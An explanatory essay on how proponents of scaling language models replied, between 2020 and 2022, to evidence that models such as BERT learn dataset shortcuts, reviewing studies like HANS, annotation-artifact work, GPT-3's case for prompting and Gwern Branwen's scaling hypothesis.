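# How scaling proponents answered the shortcut-learning objection, 2020–2022

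## The shortcut-learning objection and the three replies to it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system learns an easier rule than the one its designers intended, and that rule works on the training examples but fails on examples of a different kind. The problem became prominent in language processing between 2018 and 2020, when several research groups took models that scored well on standard tests, removed or reversed an accidental pattern in the questions, and saw the scores drop, in some cases to the level of guessing.

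The objection came as language models were growing fast and larger ones tended to score higher. Some people read the rising scores as support for the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks gain ever more general abilities as model size, data and computing power grow. If the scores came from shortcuts, they were poor evidence for that view.

### How the models learn and how researchers test them

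A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, it learns to predict missing or upcoming words across a very large and varied body of writing. BERT, the Google model at the centre of the early shortcut studies, was pretrained on 3.3 billion words (Linzen, 2020, *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*). Fine-tuning then trains the network further on labelled examples of a single task, changing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). This usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3.

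In prompting, the user gives the model a task as text and the model continues the text, with no change to its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments. Brown and colleagues call the ability to pick up a task this way "in-context learning".

For most benchmarks of the period, researchers collected one dataset and split it at random into training and test sets, so any accidental regularity in the training set also appeared in the test set. An out-of-distribution test avoids this by using examples that come from a different source than the training data or follow a different pattern.

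In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to more demanding conditions. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly labelled new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

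At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People would have chosen shape, but nothing in the data favoured it. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut is harder to detect because it works on those new examples too and fails only out of distribution. Geirhos and colleagues therefore distinguished performance on a dataset from the underlying ability, and argued that nobody should credit a model with the ability while a shortcut would explain the score equally well.

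Two related terms describe the data rather than the model. A dataset artifact is an accidental pattern that lets a model guess the label without doing the task. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general.

### Three results from 2018 and 2019

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the two main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For each premise, a worker wrote one hypothesis that had to be true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that had to be false (contradiction).

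Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can do the task without the premise, so the classifier should have scored little better than the 35% or so that comes from always choosing the most common label. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets, because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that gave away the label. To write a contradiction quickly, they used "nobody" or "never"; to write an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal"; to write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. Some of these habits probably came from the sample answers in the workers' instructions. The two datasets were not unusual. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language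 Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Adam Poliak and others in which hypothesis-only models beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten NLI datasets.

Data can contain an artifact that a serious model does not use. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"), and ran three leading NLI models on both. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On the matched MultiNLI test set, its scores were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The drop on hard items is large, but 72.7% is still far above chance, and those items may also be hard for other reasons. The finding supports the claim that benchmark scores overstated the models' ability, although it does not show that they had none.

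Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, reported a starker case. The task is to choose which of two background assumptions, called warrants, makes a given reason support a given claim. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the distractor is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, compared with 79.8% for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the answers depend on world knowledge that the dataset does not supply.

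Niven and Kao found that the word "not" helped predict the right answer. In 64% of items it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and choosing that warrant was correct 61% of the time. They then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or reason, and its best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason gained four points and adding the claim gained two, and they summed these gains to account for the full 77%. This sum is only a rough accounting, because it combines the best runs of separately trained models. Their last experiment is better evidence. For every test item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each cue word pointed equally often to either answer. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance.

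This shows that BERT, after fine-tuning on 1,210 examples full of cue words, had learned the cue words and nothing usable about arguments. The third study addressed the separate question of whether the same network could learn more from better data.

### HANS and the doctor who did not pay

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed three shortcuts that NLI models would adopt and built a test, HANS, to detect them. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. A model that follows the shortcuts gets half of HANS right.

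The broadest rule is lexical overlap, which gives the answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. For the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", this answer is right if the hypothesis is "The actor paid the doctor" and wrong if it is "The doctor paid the actor". A reader can see that the second hypothesis reverses who paid whom, but the rule ignores word order, so it returns "entailment" for both.

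BERT behaved almost exactly like that. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI it scored 84% on that dataset's own test. On HANS, where chance is 50%, McCoy and colleagues recorded these accuracies:

| Rule | Example where the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made of the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
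| Subsequence: any unbroken run of the premise's words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit of the premise follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

On passive sentences like the one about the doctor, BERT got every item right when the rule gave the correct answer and every item wrong when it didn't. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes did not come from these rules.

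McCoy and colleagues attributed much of BERT's failure to an imbalance in its training data, noting that BERT did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. Of the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, they counted 2,158 that supported the overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. About half of those 261 contained a negation, which offered a different shortcut. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100%, rounded to the nearest point, in all six cells of the table.

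That repair generalised only partly. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data and tested BERT on those, it scored perfectly on some, including simple swaps of subject and object, but still scored zero on reversed passives, the doctor-and-actor type. Both camps could cite this result, since BERT could clearly learn to use word order but did not reliably apply it to constructions missing from the added data.

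### The objection, modest and strong

Researchers had found similar problems in other tasks, such as reading comprehension, where Robin Jia and Percy Liang misled question-answering systems in 2017 by inserting an irrelevant sentence. Together, these findings support the following argument. A test from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish a model with the intended ability from one with a good shortcut, and on several prominent benchmarks, models that seemed to have the ability were using shortcuts. Larger models are better at picking up regularities of every kind, including accidental ones. A larger model's higher score is therefore weak evidence that the underlying ability has grown.

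In terms of probability, a score favours "ability" over "shortcut" only to the extent that P(score | ability) exceeds P(score | shortcut), and the studies above showed that the two were close for some benchmarks. Linzen, a co-author of the HANS paper, applied this point to the leaderboards of 2020. T5, a Google model, averaged 88.9% on the SuperGLUE language tasks, just under the human score of 89.8% and more than 20 points above BERT's score of a few months earlier. The two models differed mainly in scale. Linzen objected that such leaderboards reward models for capturing the statistical patterns of particular datasets, whether or not those patterns hold elsewhere.

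The modest form of the objection is that benchmark scores overstate ability, and that researchers need out-of-distribution tests to find out by how much. Nearly everyone who produced the evidence held this version. In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), a review of Niven and Kao's paper, Benjamin Heinzerling wrote that the failures were a reason to doubt reports of near-human performance, but that nobody was calling large models useless. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading its handler's involuntary cues.) Geirhos and colleagues likewise wrote that deep networks have the potential to solve complex problems.

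The strong form of the objection is that a system that learns statistical patterns will only ever learn shortcuts, however large it grows. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, quote a similar claim from an essay by Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Browning and LeCun were objecting to learning from text alone, which is a different complaint from the one about artifacts, but people often made the two together.

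None of the three founding studies supports the strong form of the objection, and the repair of BERT with HANS-like data counts somewhat against it. It is also unclear what could refute it. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that, at sufficient scale, any test might contain correlations complex enough to allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. They ask whether such correlations should still be called spurious. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, they should be only if they fail under some change of conditions, so a critic who cannot name such a change is no longer making the shortcut objection.

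### Who was replying

Outright believers in scale were rarer than the debate suggested. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked 327 active language-processing researchers whether existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Only 17% agreed. The respondents had guessed that 47% would, the widest gap between prediction and fact in the whole survey. (The sample covered about 5% of those eligible and leaned heavily towards the United States.)

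That statement is a strong claim, and someone can reject it and still hold that larger models, trained on more data by much the same methods, will keep gaining general ability, and that the shortcut results give little reason to expect otherwise. People who argued this in public between 2020 and 2022 are scaling proponents in the ordinary sense. Others supplied or tested a reply without sharing that outlook. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote both the Gururangan paper and the survey, objected on methodological grounds to using old, weak models as evidence about newer ones. Researchers at Microsoft and Nvidia tested prompting on a model they had built.

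### The replies and what would test them

One reply was that shortcut learning came from small models and narrow fine-tuning data, and so tells us little about large models with broad training. The claims about size and data need separate tests. Brown and colleagues wrote that models have more potential to exploit spurious correlations when they are more expressive and their training data is narrower. If so, a larger model fine-tuned on the same narrow dataset might do worse, and blaming the data does not support blaming small size. A rise in out-of-distribution accuracy as models grow, with the fine-tuning data fixed, would be evidence for the size claim, but it would be evidence against it if the rise disappeared once the fine-tuning data no longer contained the answer.

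In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. The smaller BERT scored 62.5%, up from 53.8% in earlier work, mostly because they trained it for longer. The larger BERT scored 71.4%. Two versions of RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but ten times as much pretraining text, scored 74.1% and 77.1%. They then removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap from the training data. These are the few examples that contradict the shortcut of treating word overlap as entailment. With enough of them gone, most of the models dropped to near chance, although the largest held up slightly better. On a second test, which asks whether two questions built from the same words mean the same thing, size and pretraining brought no steady gain. The four models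 scored between 36% and 43%, and a network with no pretraining scored 41%.

Another reply was that broad pretraining forces models to learn general solutions. On this view, a rule that works in one part of an enormous corpus fails elsewhere, so a model that keeps reducing its prediction error must eventually learn what the text is about. If so, a model should be able to handle shortcut-breaking examples without counterexamples in its task data, and should do so better as pretraining grows. The nearest early test, Tu and colleagues' removal experiment, went against the reply, because pretraining helped models learn from rare counterexamples but did not remove the need for them. However, their largest model had only about 355 million parameters (weights), against GPT-3's 175 billion, so a proponent could fairly answer that the prediction concerned much bigger systems. Geirhos and colleagues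 also said that pretraining of the kind used in BERT and GPT-2 had not solved the problem, but the study they cited, by Niven and Kao, tested BERT and not GPT-2. Later findings bear on the reply more directly. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Yuan and others as finding that large language models still relied on all three HANS shortcuts.

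The remaining reply was that prompting avoids dataset artifacts, because a model that never trains on a benchmark's examples cannot learn their quirks. Critics had asked for something similar. In May 2020, the month of the GPT-3 paper, Linzen recommended that researchers stop fine-tuning on the benchmarks they use for evaluation and favour models that need minimal instruction. If the reply is right, a prompted model should do about equally well on the items a shortcut gets right and the items it gets wrong. But *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 still showed a gap between the two on HANS, although its overall accuracy held up better than that of fine-tuned models.

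The examples in a few-shot prompt can also contain an artifact. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task about whether a bet was worth taking. In every solved example in the prompt, the good bets had happened to win and the bad ones to lose. Small models answered roughly at random. Larger ones picked up the accidental pattern and consistently misjudged good bets that had lost and bad bets that had won, so greater size made the shortcut worse. A zero-shot prompt avoids this problem because it has no examples. But spurious correlations that occur very broadly across the pretraining text could still mislead the model, an exception that Brown and colleagues attached to the claim. Du and colleagues describe one possible example, which is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 tended to favour answers that were common in their pretraining corpus.

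## The GPT-3 paper blames narrow fine-tuning

In the introduction to the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, Brown and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on narrow data encourages models to learn shortcuts. This is one of their three reasons for wanting models that need no fine-tuning. The other two are that labelled data for every new task is expensive to collect and that people manage with an instruction or a couple of examples.

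### The argument and its sources

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with "the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of the training distribution". Expressiveness is the range of rules a network can represent, and it increases with size. A narrow distribution is one with little variety, such as a single benchmark's training set. Developers at the time usually made a model large so that it could absorb as much as possible in pretraining, then fine-tuned it on one narrow task. On this account, the model had ample capacity to pick up accidental patterns and saw few examples that contradicted them.

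Brown and colleagues cite five studies to support their criticism of narrow fine-tuning. They cite *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* by Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) to show that larger models do not necessarily generalise better out of distribution. They cite the HANS paper and a 2019 paper by Dani Yogatama and others to show that fine-tuned models can become too specific to their training data, and Gururangan and colleagues and Niven and Kao to show that a score at human level may exaggerate ability. Three of the five are the founding studies of the shortcut-learning objection, which Brown and colleagues use as evidence against a training method. Those three studies are consistent with both this reading and the critics', because the researchers trained every model on the benchmark's own data and tried no other training method.

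The GPT-3 paper claims only that few-shot prompting has "reduced potential" to teach a model an overly narrow distribution, and that zero-shot prompting offers "potential for robustness" except, as already mentioned, against correlations that run through the pretraining corpus. If nearly all pretraining text about nurses used "she", for example, a prompted model could misread a sentence about a male nurse without having seen a labelled example. Later work on models that answer questions about images suggests that the problem is common. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes 124 spurious patterns in realistic questions and reports that even the best of 15 models often relied on them. Those models had typically been fine-tuned too, so pretraining may not be the only source. Further fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped them with patterns they had not seen but somewhat reduced their overall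 performance.

Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so they could not compare fine-tuning with prompting on the same model. They argued from how prompting works that it lowers the risk of shortcuts, but they had not yet measured whether it does. They also reported that even GPT-3 did poorly on ANLI, an inference test designed to be hard for models.

### A conflict between two replies

The argument also conflicts with the reply that blames small models, because it implies that a larger model has more potential to exploit spurious correlations in the same fine-tuning data. A proponent can cite the GPT-3 paper as support for blaming narrow data but not small models.

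The word "potential" limits the claim to what a network could learn. A network with more weights can represent more shortcuts, but it can also represent the intended rule better. Only experiments that vary network size can show which of them training will produce.

The study that the GPT-3 paper cites on this point offers limited support for its argument. Using seven datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as short reviews by film critics and long ones by the public. Their main result was that pretraining made models more robust to such changes. On a test of sentence similarity, an older type of network fell from 75.7 to 38.3 when the text changed from image captions to video captions, while RoBERTa, a pretrained model, went from 94.2 to 94.3.

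Greater size did not reduce such losses. When the text changed from news headlines to pairs of news sentences, the smaller BERT fell from 87.0 to 69.9 and the larger one from 88.3 to 63.6. When it changed from short film reviews to long ones, the smaller BERT lost 4.4 points and the larger one 5.3, though the larger one still scored slightly higher on the long reviews (88.3% against 87.5%). RoBERTa, which was pretrained on far more text, lost 2.8 points. These results are evidence that size alone does not close the gap, but they do not show that it increases reliance on shortcuts.

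The tests also changed topic and style without targeting any known shortcut. BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI's telephone transcripts scored 81.4% on other transcripts and 82.3% on letters. These similar scores may not mean that narrow fine-tuning did no harm, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both under the same procedure, and the habits that gave away the labels probably carried over.

### When size hurts and when it helps

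Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) published better evidence for the claim about expressiveness in the same month as the GPT-3 paper. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, they trained image classifiers on data with a known misleading feature. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In another, CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. They measured each classifier's error on its worst group, the kind of picture it classified least accurately. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training picture had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower.

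They explain this by what a large network can memorise. It can reach zero training error by learning what a waterbird looks like and memorising the unclear cases. Or it can go by the background and memorise the few birds that are in the wrong place. The second route takes less memorising if exceptions are rare and the background is the clearer signal. In simulations, the researchers varied both conditions:

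- the majority fraction, p = n_maj / n, which is the share of training examples where the misleading feature agrees with the label;
- the information ratio, r = σ²_core / σ²_spu, which is the noise in the true feature divided by the noise in the misleading one.

Larger models did worse on the worst group only when both p and r were high. With balanced groups (p = 0.5), they did better than small ones. In this more exact version of the GPT-3 paper's argument, expressiveness is harmful when the data is lopsided and may help otherwise.

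The effect also depended on the training method. It appeared when the researchers gave rare groups extra weight, but under ordinary training worst-group error was high at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training across more kinds of network. Networks that started from random weights got neither better nor worse with size. Pretrained ones improved with size on the bird pictures and on MultiNLI, and stayed about level on CelebA. Extra size seems to help because of pretraining, which the simulations left out.

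Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, ran the most direct test of model size on a language task. They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on the same MultiNLI data and tested them on the HANS items that break the word-overlap rule. After one pass through the data, the smaller model got 9.7% of these items right and the larger one 81.4%, though they were only two points apart on MultiNLI's own test. After six passes, the HANS scores were 76.8% and 92.4%. For this shortcut, the people who blamed small models were right, and anyone who read Brown and colleagues as predicting worse results from larger models would have been wrong. The improvement did not extend to paraphrase pairs that break a similar rule, where both sizes of RoBERTa stayed below 25%.

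### A few hundred counterexamples

Tu and colleagues had already found a likely reason for this difference. They counted 727 training pairs in MultiNLI that contradict the overlap rule (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261). Their removal experiment took out only 6.4% of the training data, but most models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. So the models' robustness depended on a small set of examples in the fine-tuning data.

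Rare examples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Some patterns also need more examples than others. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on HANS items, accuracy quickly reached 100%. On paraphrase pairs with swapped words, the models struggled to reach about 90% even with 11,990 examples. The ordinary paraphrase training set contains only 247 such pairs, which would explain why neither model size nor pretraining helped much on them.

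These results partly reconcile the two replies. A dataset is narrow, for this purpose, if it has too few counterexamples to a shortcut, and a larger pretrained model needs fewer of them, though it still needs some. Bandel and colleagues suggest that this ability comes from pretraining, because larger models were 15–33% better than smaller ones at predicting improbable sentences but only 4–8% better on probable ones. That evidence is suggestive, but they did not show that predicting improbable sentences better is what lets larger models learn from fewer counterexamples.

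### The same model before and after fine-tuning

If narrow fine-tuning causes shortcuts, a model should rely on them less before fine-tuning than after. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues tested this on the larger RoBERTa in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021). They turned each inference question into a sentence with a missing word, so the model could answer by filling in "yes", "maybe" or "no" without training on the task. They then fine-tuned the model on up to 512 examples per label.

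| | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained weights | 82.7% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at the benchmark and worse at the items designed to expose shortcuts. On the overlap items that break the rule, its accuracy dropped below 10%. The penalty recovered most of the loss on HANS, which supports the view that fine-tuning had overwritten something useful. This is the best evidence for Brown and colleagues' diagnosis. But the zero-shot model got only about half of MultiNLI right, where chance is a third.

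### Prompting and fine-tuning at equal size

A fair comparison of the two methods also has to use models of the same size, and early comparisons did not. Researchers who found prompting more robust had mostly compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models like RoBERTa, which has about one five-hundredth as many weights. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used seven sizes of OPT, a family of openly available models with 125 million to 30 billion weights. Each model got 16 labelled examples, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, and was then tested on the word-overlap part of HANS.

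When the examples came from RTE, a small inference dataset, fine-tuning beat prompting by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion, but trailed by 2 points at 30 billion. With examples from MultiNLI, fine-tuning led by 9 points at 6.7 billion and 8 points at 13 billion, and the two methods tied at 30 billion. Below 6.7 billion, they were never more than 3 points apart. The older practice of comparing a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one would have favored prompting, because the prompted 30-billion model beat the fine-tuned 125-million model by 11 points on RTE. Much of prompting's apparent robustness may therefore have come from model size.

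A model has little chance to learn a dataset's spurious patterns from sixteen examples, so this is a mild form of the fine-tuning that Brown and colleagues had in mind. Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned on up to 128 examples and found that more examples improved the larger models on HANS, while the smallest improved only on the benchmark itself. They think model size explains why Utama and colleagues saw the opposite in a model with about 350 million parameters. Results also varied widely depending on which examples were drawn. When prompted with MultiNLI examples, the 30-billion-parameter model did well on HANS in only 4 of 10 runs.

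The case for prompting rests on the assumption that a model which has seen fewer task examples will have learned fewer of their quirks. For example, a model that is never trained on SNLI examples containing the word "cat" cannot learn that "cat" goes with the contradiction label in that dataset. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested the assumption on 14 datasets by comparing models with equal accuracy on familiar data and checking whether those that had needed fewer examples did better on unfamiliar data.

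In tests by Liu and colleagues, changes that let models learn from fewer examples made them more robust only sometimes. Larger versions of BERT needed fewer examples on every task but were more robust, on average, only in judging whether a review was positive. More pretraining text improved robustness in judging reviews and in inference, but not in answering questions about a passage. Phrasing the task as a prompt during fine-tuning helped when examples were few, but in inference the benefit was gone by about 1,000 examples. Zero-shot prompting, which uses no task examples, was no more robust than this prompted fine-tuning and sometimes less so. These results count against the simple assumption that models are more robust when they need fewer task examples, although the study did not test few-shot prompts and varied size only among models far smaller than GPT-3.

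Few-shot prompts can also contain shortcuts, as in the betting task described earlier. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, found the same across classification and extraction tasks, and again larger models were more likely to use the shortcuts. The claim about expressiveness holds here, but for few-shot prompting, the method that was supposed to reduce the risk. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested over 20 models in several ways and concluded that scaling alone did not make them robust enough.

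### Fine-tuning as post-training

The choice between prompting and fine-tuning has since become less sharp, because developers now usually fine-tune a language model before the public prompts it. This post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and give useful answers, and its data can contain artifacts as well. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted some deliberately. They used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights and three methods of training:

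- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good answers;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer;
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a related method that needs only a verdict of good or bad on each answer.

They built nine training sets covering arithmetic, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints. Each set had a planted pattern that affected either 10% or 90% of the data. They used three model sizes and three methods, which made 162 trained models, and tested these on more varied questions. Two of the nine patterns show how far the results diverged. In one, every affected arithmetic answer lay between 1 and 5. In the other, the "correct" response to every affected question about a document was "no answer". The table gives accuracy with 10% and then 90% of the data affected.

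| Method | Model size | Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | Documents, "no answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 billion | 48.2% → 54.6% | 44.2% → 12.2% |
| SFT | 8 billion | 51.0% → 62.6% | 48.2% → 13.3% |
| SFT | 70 billion | 62.2% → 75.8% | 47.2% → 7.0% |
| DPO | 3 billion | 69.2% → 68.8% | 26.7% → 26.9% |
| DPO | 8 billion | 80.2% → 79.6% | 31.3% → 25.0% |
| DPO | 70 billion | 86.6% → 85.4% | 34.8% → 33.3% |
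| KTO | 3 billion | 71.4% → 68.2% | 28.2% → 21.9% |
| KTO | 8 billion | 81.0% → 75.2% | 29.7% → 6.9% |
| KTO | 70 billion | 87.6% → 82.0% | 34.1% → 31.2% |

Heavier contamination did little harm in arithmetic, and accuracy even rose under supervised fine-tuning. The results on the document questions are closer to what Brown and colleagues feared. Supervised fine-tuning on the "no answer" data badly hurt all three models, and the largest lost the most, 40 points compared with 32 for the smallest. Under the other two methods, DPO and KTO, the largest model lost less than 3 points, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 6 with DPO and 23 with KTO.

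The other results do not settle the matter. Planting a particular word or a date in the correct answers to questions about documents barely affected supervised fine-tuning, and on two of the three instruction tasks nearly every model scored close to zero however it was trained. Shuieh and colleagues say that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive. They trained only one model for each combination, so chance could account for many of the smaller differences. The collapse on "no answer" is too large to be chance, but it is an extreme case, since the model was trained to decline in nine of every ten examples.

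## Gwern Branwen argues that broad pretraining forces general solutions

Larger pretrained models needed fewer counterexamples to stop relying on a shortcut. Bandel and colleagues tentatively credited pretraining but did not explain why training to predict text would have that effect. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, offered an explanation in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that a model can predict a large and varied corpus well only by learning general rules, because shortcuts eventually predict worse.

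Branwen (2020) dated the essay 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper came out, but he kept revising it. One passage is dated 26 October 2020 and a footnote is dated December 2020. He also cites a 2021 paper on sudden transitions in learning. The essay included his doubts about the argument by November 2021, when a critic quoted them in a post.

### From lazy networks to general algorithms

"Neural nets are lazy", Branwen writes. He pictures a large network as a huge collection of sub-models, each a possible solution. The ones that memorise pieces of the data or rely on superficial features are the quickest to learn and the easiest to represent. If the network is small, the data limited or the training short, the network ends up with one of these. On this point he agrees with the researchers who found the shortcuts.

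Branwen disagrees with them about what happens with more data, and his main example is arithmetic. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for a general method of addition, so at first memorising takes less room. A table covering all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers would fit, but there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers. A sub-model that memorised every sum in a web-sized corpus would have to be enormous, and one that memorised only some would predict the others badly. Eventually addition itself becomes the simplest way to predict sums accurately, and Branwen expects the network to switch to it, perhaps abruptly. He explains few-shot learning the same way, arguing that the corpus contains so many slightly different tasks that a general method of learning tasks predicts better than a separate solution for each.

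Branwen's argument requires some preference for simple solutions, since training could otherwise produce a large lookup table. He suggests that the many overfitted sub-models inside a big network average out and leave the simple ones, though he says that researchers still debate why large networks generalise. He also cites video game experiments in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at other levels, while agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

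Branwen does not expect models to generalise on every problem. Some problems are so common that a separate solution for each works well. For example, a classifier with thousands of pictures of dogs and of cats can learn the two separately without learning what they share. Other problems are so rare that a network can do little better than memorise the answers. General methods help with the problems in between, which resemble one another without being the same. A model could therefore still learn shortcuts for both the most common and the rarest patterns in the corpus.

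### Counting bits per character

Branwen measures a model's progress by its loss in bits per character. If the model gave probability p to the character that actually came next, its loss on that character is −log₂ p. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, an even choice between two characters costs 1 bit, and a blind guess among the 256 possible values of a byte costs 8. Averaging over a long text gives the model's score. He describes training as a series of stages, with figures that he calls illustrative and bases on watching small networks learn:

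| Average loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, with punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order for "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns and recognisable genres; text sounds human for a few sentences |
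| About 0.7 | As much as a person, on his estimate |

Branwen uses a pronoun example to show how small the gains are late in training. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", any reader would notice if "he" replaced "she". A model that has not learned how names relate to gender gives the two pronouns equal probability, which adds 1 bit to its loss. Perfect knowledge of gender would remove that bit, and since the sentence has 73 characters, the loss would fall by about 0.014 bits per character (Branwen says barely under 0.02). Learning which words exist reduced the loss by roughly a hundred times as much.

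Branwen concludes that the last bits of loss a model eliminates are the most valuable. Once a model has learned the easy statistical patterns, its remaining errors involve questions such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. Correcting each of these lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, so a tiny improvement late in training could reflect a large gain in understanding.

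By the same arithmetic, a model can fail completely at one skill and still have a low average loss. If one model scores 2.000 bits and another 1.986, the second may have learned gender, or it may just have become slightly better at spelling surnames. Benchmark averages had the same weakness in Bandel and colleagues' experiment, where two models with similar MultiNLI scores had very different scores on HANS.

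### From ideal prediction to achievable loss

Branwen writes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction". Even if this is true, nobody will train an ideal predictor, and the claim does not show what a model has learned at an achievable loss.

Branwen raises this problem himself. He calls the argument "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him, because it reminded him of algorithms that solve every problem in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe. He suggests that the necessary text might not exist, the models might be far too small, or the architecture might be wrong. A model might also spend all its training on surface patterns and more facts and never learn to reason, a possibility close to the shortcut objection.

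Branwen answers that "apparently, it would've worked fine", and his evidence is that GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a prompt that GPT-2 could not. This comparison is the decisive step in his argument, and it is good evidence that ability grew, but it does not show which rules GPT-3 was using. Finding that out takes a test like HANS.

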